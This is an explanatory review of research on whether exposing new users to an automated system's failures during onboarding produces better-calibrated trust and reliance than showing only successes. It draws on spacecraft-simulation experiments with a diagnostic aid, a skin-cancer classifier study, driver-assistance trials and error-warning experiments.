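# Showing AI failures to new users: does it build more accurate trust than hiding them?

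## What is accurate trust in an AI system, and how is it measured?

Accurate trust in an AI system, which researchers usually call calibrated trust, matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. At work, AI systems often advise people who make the final decision, and those people benefit fully only if they follow good advice and reject bad advice.

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users form a lasting picture of a system early. This gives some importance to onboarding, the instruction and practice a user gets before using a system for real work. Onboarding can be a polished demonstration, which shows only successes, or it can include failure exposure, in which users see or experience the system's errors. Either kind can come with performance feedback, which tells users after a case whether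 they and the system were right.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions AI researchers still use, describe the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An instructor introducing such a system to a new crew could run practice voyages on which it always holds its course. The officers would learn what the system can do but not how it fails. Or the instructor could corrupt the position data in a simulator and see how long the officers take to notice. But that exercise could also make them trust the system too little. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation. A crew that had seen the navigation system fail in a simulator might likewise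 refuse to use it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the system's output. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An officer may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or doubt it but use it because the job requires it.

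Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output that would have improved the result. Older work on automation uses the similar terms misuse and disuse. One source of overreliance is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias, a closely related idea, is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. It produces omission errors (an officer misses a drifting ship because no alarm has sounded) and commission errors (the officer follows a wrong course correction). Algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err even when it outperforms the alternative, makes under-reliance more likely.

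People who trust automation are not always worse at catching its failures. In a 1993 experiment reported by Lee and See, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason to measure people's attitudes towards automation separately from their behaviour.

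A user needs to know a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it handles well and those it gets wrong. Lee and See have no single term for this knowledge, but they distinguish three related properties of trust. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. A ship's officer with high functional specificity might trust a system to hold a heading but doubt its position fixes near the coast. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust" and recommend that training cover how the situation affects what the automation can do.

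### Bias and sensitivity

Training can make users accept more or less of a system's output regardless of its quality, and it can also make them better at telling good output from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, has a separate measure for each change.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to advice-taking. Correct advice plays the part of the signal. Let H be the share of correct advice that a user follows and F the share of wrong advice that the same user follows. Then

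- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A user with a d′ of zero follows good and bad advice equally often. A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice, and a negative c a general tendency to accept it.

Berger and colleagues fitted this model to ten datasets with over 41,000 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people, on problems from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When a person's own answer differed from the AI's, the person switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Putting those pooled rates into the formulas gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means that people were reluctant to change their answers and only slightly less reluctant when the AI was right.

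The remedy depends on the task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Taking more of the AI's advice would have helped them a great deal, and training that made them warier would have done harm. In a dataset on the sentiment of book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias was already near neutral, and the room for improvement was in their sensitivity.

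### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a user does 100 cases each of task A and task B. The AI is right on 90% of task A and 60% of task B, so it gives 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The user alone is right on 75% of each task, and can tell A from B but not whether an individual answer is right. The possible policies give the following results.

| Policy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed | Final accuracy |
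| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Never follow it | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Follow it at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Follow it on A only | 60% | 20% | 82.5% |
| Follow it on B only | 40% | 80% | 67.5% |

Following the AI raises expected accuracy by 15 percentage points over working alone on each A case and lowers it by 15 on each B case. If the user follows the AI on a share a of the A cases and a share b of the B cases, final accuracy is 75 + 7.5 × (a − b) percent. Accuracy depends only on the difference between a and b, so a user who goes from following all the advice to following 70% of it on both tasks becomes more cautious but no more accurate. A user who follows 90% of the advice on A and 40% on B reaches 78.75%. A user who wrongly learns that the AI is better at B, and so follows it more often there, scores below the 75% reached by following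 it equally often on both tasks.

In signal-detection terms, following the AI at random gives a d′ of zero, however often the user does it, and lower trust changes only c. Following it only on A gives a d′ of about 1.1. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from relying too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. The user who follows at random half the time relies on the AI as often as the user who follows it only on A, so the 7.5-point difference between them comes entirely from failing to tell the tasks apart.

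The example deliberately gives the AI and the user the same average accuracy. Had the AI been right on 95% of A and 85% of B, the user should have followed it on both tasks and scored 90%. Seeing its failures on B and deciding to handle B alone would have lowered the overall score to 85%. Users should therefore rely on the AI up to the point where it stops outperforming them, which may be well beyond the point where it starts making visible mistakes. An employer could publish a dashboard of measured performance by type of task. Without one, users have to work out from experience where that point is.

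### What the measures miss

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants mark on a scale how much they trust the system, sometimes once and sometimes after every few cases. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted images, first alone and on a later day with advice from a mock AI. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, then its accuracy fell in steps to about 45% and recovered. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more to wrong advice (−0.39). High trust went with a bias toward following advice, rather than sensitivity to whether the advice was right.

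The ratings also shifted while the advice was bad and did not return to their earlier level when it improved, although performance did. Trust rose at that point according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its discussion, so the direction is unclear. People answering such questions may not even have trust in mind, since ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy correlated at .87 to .93 in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026).

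Measuring how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice comes closer to what matters, but researchers often don't report both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected because they measured appropriate reliance. Thirteen explicitly reported overreliance and eight under-reliance, so at least five reported overreliance without under-reliance, though some of those may have captured under-reliance with another metric. If a study measures only overreliance, anything that scares people off the system looks like a success. Some studies count only how often users agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer, and neither figure shows whether the AI was right.

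Another problem with measuring agreement is that accepting advice doesn't show reliance if the user would have given the same answer anyway, a point *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also makes. The usual solution is to record the user's own answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Researchers can then look only at cases where that answer differs from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often users who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often users who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Peters and Scharlau's participants, for example, accepted wrong advice in 45% of cases overall, but in only about 35% of those where their own earlier answer had differed from it.

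Ventura and colleagues point out that making people commit to an answer before they see the advice is a known way to reduce overreliance, so this procedure may itself make users more careful than they would be in ordinary use. Studies also use the same labels for different measures, so a percentage reported as "correct AI reliance" is ambiguous without a definition. Passi and colleagues count any agreement with correct advice, even if the user was right from the start, whereas *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts only users who were wrong and changed their answer.

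Final accuracy, the share of cases in which the user's last answer is right, was the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's sample, used in 16 of the 22 studies. It is also what an employer cares about most. But it combines the user's skill, the AI's skill and the user's judgement about when to rely on the AI. People who accepted every verdict on the hotel reviews would have scored 87% without distinguishing correct verdicts from incorrect ones, and that score would last only as long as the AI stayed accurate. Final accuracy is also weak evidence about other workplaces when the participants are not the people who would use the system. In this sample, 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

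Researchers can also measure calibration directly, as the difference between a user's rated trust and the AI's measured accuracy. Ventura and colleagues did this against several benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each participant had seen. The result depends on the benchmark, and even more on whether researchers average over tasks. In the two-task example, a user who reports 75% trust on both tasks is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell which task the AI does better. A user who reports 80% for A and 50% for B is ten points too low on both. But if this second user compared those ratings with their own accuracy of 75%, they would follow the AI only on A and get the best score in the table.

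Scoring each decision by how the case turned out can mislead too. The user who follows the AI only on A rejects 60 right answers on B, and all 60 count as errors if the measure is how much correct advice was rejected. Passi and colleagues use a distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the output was right, and strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the user had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. By the strategy-graded standard, that user made no mistakes. They consider this standard the better fit for generative AI, where an answer may be partly right or nobody may have a correct answer to compare it with. Applying it requires a good estimate of how well the AI and the user each perform on that kind of task.

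Many studies of failure exposure report that trust fell afterwards. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether people relied less on wrong advice or on right advice. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. These participants gained less from right advice than the others did, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from zero.

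Suppose three users of the two-task system start out following it on everything. After a course on its failures, all three give it the same lower trust rating and follow it on half of their cases. The first stops following it on task B and now scores 82.5%, up from 75%. The second follows it on a random half of cases and still scores 75%. The third, who happened to see the system's rare failures on task A, stops following it there and falls to 67.5%. A study that reports only the fall in trust would record the same result for all three.

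## Does living through failures in training work better than a warning?

Warning people that a system can fail takes almost no effort, and many chatbots do it with a short notice. Letting people experience failures takes time and either a simulator or a set of prepared cases. In papers published between 2006 and 2012, Dietrich Manzey and other psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether adding this experience to a warning works better than a warning alone. They warned every participant that an automated aid could fail, but only some participants saw it fail before the failure on which they were tested. Because everyone was warned, we can't tell from these experiments how much the warning itself achieved.

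### The simulated spacecraft

Participants operated AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems keep cabin conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within a target range until a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks. Operators then have to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. They also have to record a reading once a minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears, so they can't give the life-support system their full attention.

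An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) raises an alarm when something goes wrong and displays a diagnosis of the fault, usually with a list of steps to take. A missed alarm can lead to an omission error, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a commission error.

Operators can check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it, and it disappears after ten seconds. The researchers could therefore measure complacency directly from the log of clicks, without having to ask people how much they trusted the aid.

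Participants knew how to check this way because they had spent about four hours on an earlier day learning to diagnose faults without any aid. A few readings were usually enough to confirm or refute a diagnosis. Many people who use AI at work have neither that training nor such a quick way to check.

### When the aid misses a fault

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) analysed data from 23 of 24 engineering students, excluding one who had not followed the procedure. The students trained with a diagnostic aid called AFIRA in three 20-minute units with ten faults in total. The experimenters told everyone that AFIRA might fail and that they should cross-check it. AFIRA then correctly diagnosed all ten faults for the warning-only group, but for the experience group it missed two and correctly diagnosed the other eight.

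Participants wrote down each fault they noticed, and after each unit the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. Bahner and colleagues did this to make sure that the experience group noticed both misses. The training therefore combined exposure to failures with feedback, and the result may not hold for people who have to discover the failures themselves.

A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed the same day. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

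| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and experience of misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission error at the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Commission error at the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 people against 2 of 11, so the comparison leaves out a couple of participants. A difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the training had no effect. If one person in each group had behaved differently, making it 7 of 10 against 3 of 11, that figure would be about 6%. Experiencing misses in training very probably helped, but these results don't justify expecting a reduction of 60 percentage points elsewhere.

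The experience group was also more watchful before faults occurred in the test. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, while the aid indicated no problem, members of this group opened about 19 readings a minute, against 14 in the warning-only group. But the people who caught the first fault the aid missed had not been checking measurably more than those who overlooked it. A real difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Training may also have helped in some other way, for instance by teaching people what a fault looks like without an alarm.

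### Why one real failure closed the gap

By the time AFIRA missed its second fault, the warning-only group had already experienced one miss. Most of them had failed to react to the first missed fault before a reading passed its outer limit, and they presumably realised afterwards that the aid had not reported it. Their error rate fell from 80% on the first missed fault to 22% on the second. Bahner and colleagues attribute the fall to the direct effect of experiencing a failure. The second fault may instead have been easier to spot, but then the experience group should probably have improved too, and its rate stayed at 18.2%.

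So both groups learned the same lesson, one in training and the other during the test, and the training made a difference only at the first failure. Whether that justifies the cost of a simulator depends on how much harm a first failure can do. On a spacecraft, it could be fatal. An untrained clerk whose software makes several obvious mistakes a day would catch up with a trained colleague within half a day.

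Psychologists treat the first failure after a long run of correct performance as a separate problem. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined it for both wrong and missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. In his lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens discusses failures so rare that a typical user never meets one. He recommends exposing operators to a failure during training, which he calls "inoculation", so that a failure in real use won't be their first. He credits the idea to the Berlin group.

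This argument gets stronger as failures get rarer, because people then can't learn much about them from ordinary use. The Berlin experiments only partly support it, because AFIRA missed two of ten faults in training and two of fourteen in the test, far above the one-in-a-thousand failure rate on Wickens's slides.

### Lessons about one kind of failure

Seeing the aid miss faults in training did not protect people from its later wrong diagnosis. By the last fault of the test, the warning-only group had seen AFIRA miss two faults and the experience group had seen it miss four, including those in training. About three-quarters of each group still ordered the wrong repair it suggested. The groups had also checked its earlier diagnoses equally often, opening on average 60% of the relevant readings before accepting one.

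Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed the wrong diagnosis. But people who made commission errors were no more likely than others to make omission errors, and they had watched just as closely for missed alarms. Checking the aid's diagnoses and watching for faults it misses seem to be separate habits.

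An experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, produced the opposite pattern. Participants who experienced false diagnoses from the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only heard that it might fail, but they did not check more when the aid reported no fault.

The finding about those quiet periods came from an exploratory analysis, which would be weak evidence by itself. But Bahner and colleagues then predicted, before their own experiment, that missed faults would change only how people treated the alarms, and they found exactly that. Finding no effect among 23 people doesn't prove that there is none. Still, the two experiments used opposite kinds of failure, and each produced an effect only on the matching kind of checking, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

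In Lee and See's terms, the participants showed high functional specificity, because they became warier of one function without distrusting the whole aid. This suggests that showing people failures need not deter them from using a useful system, though Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust does spread between functions. Functional specificity also makes training longer. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course meant to prevent misuse in general should include failures of every automated function. Two kinds of staged failure might be enough for AFIRA, which has two functions that matter here, but an assistant that summarises documents, writes code and answers legal questions would need many more.

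The specificity in these experiments is between functions of the aid, such as raising alarms and making diagnoses. An aid's reliability can also vary between cases within one function, for example if it diagnoses leaks well and sensor defects badly. Bahner and colleagues scheduled AFIRA's failures in advance and describe no pattern that would have let participants predict which faults it would miss. Participants could learn to check the alarms more often, but not which cases most needed checking.

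### How long the effect lasts

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. This version of AFIRA also carried out the repair once the operator had confirmed its diagnosis. Everyone practised with a flawless aid, but the experimenters told them that it was highly, not perfectly, reliable and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. For a randomly chosen half, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one.

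The early failure came at the start of the main session rather than in training, so this is not strictly a test of onboarding. But it addresses the same question of whether people who have seen a failure cope better with the next one. The table shows how many people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
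| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, an earlier failure cut commission errors by about three-quarters. The result is statistically significant by Reichenbach and colleagues' calculation, but with a standard correction for small counts it is borderline at the usual 5% threshold.

Nearly all the benefit came from participants who saw only five correct diagnoses in between. After twenty correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the difference was three people against two. Reichenbach and colleagues found that the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on errors, but there were only eleven errors in total, too few to establish whether the protection faded or lasted.

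In the two-hour sessions, people who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others opened 92.0%. The gap did not narrow significantly over the session, which is evidence of a lasting effect. The extra checking took no measurable extra time.

Trust ratings dropped sharply after the early failure, then partly recovered over about twenty correct diagnoses, but never reached those of participants who had seen no failure. People kept checking as carefully as before while their trust recovered, so a researcher who had asked only about trust might have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

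Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the same 88 students again as the second of two experiments, so the result counts only once. They acknowledge that complacency and automation bias usually develop over months and years of work, which a laboratory has to compress into a few hours. They did not test whether seeing one staged failure in training still affects an operator after nearly a year of correct diagnoses.

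### Checking without noticing

The other experiment in that article helps explain why warnings fall short. Manzey and colleagues assigned 56 engineering students either to work without an aid or to use one of three versions of AFIRA. Users of the aid practised with correct diagnoses only, and the experimenters warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses and one wrong one.

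Between 36% and 50% of users followed the wrong diagnosis, depending on the version, and the differences between versions could have been due to chance. Of the 14 people who worked without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not hard to diagnose, and the aid's wrong answer misled its users.

These users had not ignored the warning, since they opened about 93% of the readings they needed over the session. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Once the readings contradicted the aid, the people who caught the error spent more time on each one, while those who missed it continued at their usual pace.

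Manzey and colleagues suspected that people were looking at the readings without taking them in. To test this in the experiment with 88 students, they stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked participants what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other five had opened everything, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the actual flow was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

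Telling people to check can thus make them click without paying much attention. Perhaps experiencing a failure works better because it gives people an example of a reading that contradicts the aid, so they know what to look for. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. If it is right, training should make people work out for themselves what is wrong with a faulty diagnosis, and an instructor who only counts how often trainees verify the aid's output will overestimate how much they have learned.

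Participants also had good reason to accept most of AFIRA's diagnoses. With the aid, they diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, and about 98% of all 19 faults when the one wrong diagnosis is included, compared with an average of 91% for people working without it. Training that made people reject diagnoses indiscriminately would have done more harm than good. Bahner, Reichenbach and their colleagues do not report how often people who had seen a failure rejected a correct diagnosis, so their experiments show less overreliance but do not measure under-reliance. The extra checking, at least, did not slow people down.

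### A more informative warning

Participants in these experiments heard a general warning that the aid might fail and that they should check it, but not which function would fail or how often. In the experiment on missed faults, the experience group also had better information, because its members knew that AFIRA had missed the fault altogether in two cases out of ten, while the warning-only group had just watched it get ten out of ten right.

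Some of the advantage of experience may therefore have come from the facts people learned from it. An instructor could have told the warning-only group that the aid had missed two of the last ten faults and that every diagnosis it gave had been correct. No group in the Berlin experiments received such a detailed warning, so the experiments don't show whether people need to experience a failure or only hear about it in enough detail.

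Wickens thinks that learning from experience is more robust than learning from a description. But he also recommends explaining to people, before they use an automated system, how it works and in what conditions it fails. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose sensors cannot pick up low contrast in poor visibility. Knowing this is more useful to a driver than knowing that the car sometimes makes mistakes, because the driver can take more care in fog.

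### Can training prevent automation bias?

Two years after the experiment on missed faults, Manzey and Raja Parasuraman published a review that seems to contradict it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that practice alone does not overcome complacency. It reports both problems in experts as well as novices, so the Berlin results probably do not reflect a weakness peculiar to students. These experiments did not test whether a staged failure helps experienced operators as much as it helped engineering students.

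The size of the problem also varied widely among similar students doing almost the same task. Reichenbach and colleagues note that in their group's earlier experiments, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis after the aid had worked properly for a while. That range is much wider than the 16-point difference that an early failure made in their own experiment. Anyone planning a course for a different system would have to measure how often its users follow wrong advice, before and after training, rather than take the rate from these studies.

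The review's conclusion is consistent with the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of eleven people who had experienced missed faults in training still overlooked the first one in the test, and two of the 44 who had seen a false diagnosis still followed the next. The conclusion also fits the results of the warning-only groups, who made many errors despite instructions and practice with a flawless aid. It is too strong if it means that no training helps, but Manzey does not seem to hold that view. In the 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues write that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" to automation bias, and they cite the review when they suggest using such experience in operator training.

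## Do examples of failure at onboarding work better than examples of success?

The Berlin participants saw the aid fail while they were operating it, after hours of preparation. Most employers will give new users a much shorter introduction, either a few of the system's outputs or a page describing what it does. Whoever prepares that material has to decide whether to include the system's failures.

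A few experiments in skin-cancer screening, driving and simulated diagnosis varied what people heard or saw about a system's weaknesses while keeping the system the same. None used a language model, so any conclusions about chatbots are inferences.

### Confident and unconfident examples

In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to judge the predictions of a real classifier that had learned to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each participant saw 15 cases. Each case included a photograph of the lesion, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score based on how well the image fitted the classifier's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated how accurate it was. They did not diagnose the cases themselves,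 and nobody told them which predictions were right.

Before the cases, each participant received one of five introductions, chosen at random. The table gives the average of the two trust ratings in each group.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions (0–100) |
| --- | --- |
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus a demonstration of fragility | 73 |

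In the demonstration, participants saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Examples of confident and unconfident predictions did not differ in their effect. Only the introduction that demonstrated the classifier's fragility differed reliably from the one without examples. Unexpectedly, people who saw the demonstration trusted the classifier's predictions about six points more. They also rated its accuracy about six points higher than people who saw no examples, and nearly five points higher than people who saw only confident predictions, although the paper's discussion reports no difference in rated accuracy between the demonstration and confident-prediction groups.

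The frank account of a weakness may have made the whole introduction more believable, or participants may have noticed that the test used unaltered photographs and concluded that the weakness would not matter there. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and chance may account for part of the difference. With five groups, there are ten possible comparisons on each measure, and in any one comparison a gap of this size would occur by chance between 1% and 3% of the time. A longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed a similar gap, but it was no longer significant once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, such as how readily they trust AI in general. The gap in the case-by-case ratings remained significant after that adjustment.

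Higher trust might still have been more accurate. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance. The group that saw the demonstration and the group without examples differed in calibration on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. But a group that gives higher ratings tends to be closer to a high benchmark and further from a low one. Average trust in all five groups was about right when compared with the share of correct predictions participants had seen, so any introduction had little room to improve the average, though it could still have affected individuals' calibration.

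### Why this was a weak test of showing failures

The "negative" examples in this experiment were low-confidence predictions, not proven errors. Users can already see from the scores when confidence is low. The dangerous cases are those in which the classifier is confident and wrong, and the examples did not prepare users for them. High-confidence and low-confidence examples may also teach much the same thing, since someone who has learned what a high-confidence prediction looks like can also recognise a low-confidence one.

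No group received a polished demonstration, either. All participants read about the risks and promise of medical AI, learned a standard checklist for spotting melanoma, and were told in plain terms how accurate the system was overall. They could also page through sample predictions before the task began, and the typical participant did so 13 times. Even the group "without examples" had therefore seen quite a few, so two more probably made little difference.

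The experiment also says nothing directly about reliance, because participants never had to act on a prediction.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant judged one of five sets of cases. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. The difference was much larger for the gap between ratings and performance, where the set explained about 31% of the variation on average and the introduction added about 3%.

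But they computed most of their benchmarks from the set itself. If everyone had given a rating of 70 without looking, people whose set contained 60% correct predictions would have been ten points too high, and people with 75% correct would have been five points too low. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, though nobody had noticed anything. So the 31% partly reflects how the benchmarks were computed, and it is poor evidence that people noticed the quality of the predictions. Their ratings also did not move measurably closer to the classifier's performance over the 15 cases.

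### Drivers who knew about the problems beforehand

Research on driving contrasts hiding failures with telling users about them much more sharply. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied a system that holds a car at a set speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

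*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis, also reports the experiment. Three matched groups of 17 people read different descriptions of the same system. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out the problems that drivers would meet, and one was too critical and included problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

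Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they encountered the system's problems on the road. It also rose, from a lower starting point, among drivers given the overcritical description. Drivers given the idealised description began with slightly higher trust, which then fell from drive to drive and did not recover. By the end, the other two groups' beliefs about what the system could do had moved closer to those of the correctly informed group, but their levels of trust had diverged.

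All three groups used the same system, so their differing levels of trust can't have matched its performance equally well. The thesis doesn't compare the trust ratings with a measure of the system's capability, so we can't tell which group was closest. People who knew about the failures in advance came to trust the system more as they used it, which is evidence against reading the idealised group's drop in trust as a healthy correction, even if it looks like one when viewed alone. The idealised group seems to have reacted to the surprise, or to being misled by the description, as well as to the failures themselves.

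The experiment also measured how much participants worked, while driving, on a visual task unrelated to the road. A driver who expects trouble should do less of it. Correctly informed drivers cut back as they approached a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. This resembles the Berlin result on missed faults, except that reading a description was enough to make drivers cautious before they had experienced a failure.

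The overcritical description lowered trust at first, but the effect did not last. Drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered, and by the second drive they were already paying less attention to them. Forgetting was harmless in this experiment because those problems did not exist. But a driver could go months or years without being able to tell a false warning from a true one about a rare problem.

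A follow-up on real roads suggests that true warnings fade in this way. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed new users of adaptive cruise control. As the thesis reports, fifteen drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust levelled off at a fairly high level after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. But they tended to forget the limitations they had not come across. The thesis recommends periodic reminders, which the car's display could show. Because all the drivers had read the same manual, the study can't show how people would have fared with less information.

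### Mentioning a failure and emphasising it

An introduction can mention every limitation and still leave people overconfident. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a report from the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety organisation, describes an experiment with 90 drivers who had never used a car that steers and controls its speed at the same time. Half learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Both systems were actually Cadillac's Super Cruise, and both versions of the material contained all the important safety information.

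Drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker in the road or a vehicle drifting into its lane, even though their training material included an explicit statement that it would not. The tone of the introduction influenced their beliefs more than that statement did.

Everyone then drove about 31 miles of real motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system switched itself off unexpectedly, they were also more likely to take five seconds or more to respond. The slow responses are the better evidence of overreliance. Whether drivers need to keep their hands on the wheel depends on how well the system steers, but taking five seconds to respond when nothing is steering is dangerous.

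Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. This seems to conflict with the simulator study, where experience brought the groups' beliefs together. The results probably differ because every simulated drive included the problems that the idealised description had left out. A person on a single motorway trip is unlikely to meet a worker standing in the lane, so drivers saw nothing that contradicted the mistaken belief, and a smooth drive may well have seemed to confirm it.

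The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so the name alone may account for some of the effect. It also compared two slanted introductions without a neutral one, so it is impossible to tell how much "AutonoDrive" raised confidence and how much "DriveAssist" lowered it.

*Mapping the Quality of Drivers' Mental Models to Safety and Performance*, another AAA Foundation study, used a driving simulator at the University of Iowa to compare 39 drivers who understood adaptive cruise control well with 39 who understood it poorly. Both groups learned to turn the system on and adjust it, but only the first received detailed information. Drivers with a strong understanding responded earlier when the system failed to detect an object ahead. However, the researchers had sorted people by a screening questionnaire rather than at random, and drivers who already knew more may also have been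 more careful.

### Warnings without examples

The simplest introduction is a sentence saying that the system can be wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such sentences in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants made each diagnosis by judging whether dark or light cells predominated in a picture of tissue. A simulated AI gave a recommendation on each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% cells of one colour and 60% of the other. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

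In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, half read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible", can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample on which the AI was always wrong.

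| What people had read | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors afterwards, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| No general warning | about 30% | about 28% |

The right-hand column shows people repeating the AI's mistakes when they no longer had its help. Vicente and Matute call this the acquisition of AI bias. In the second experiment, a warning at the start roughly halved it.

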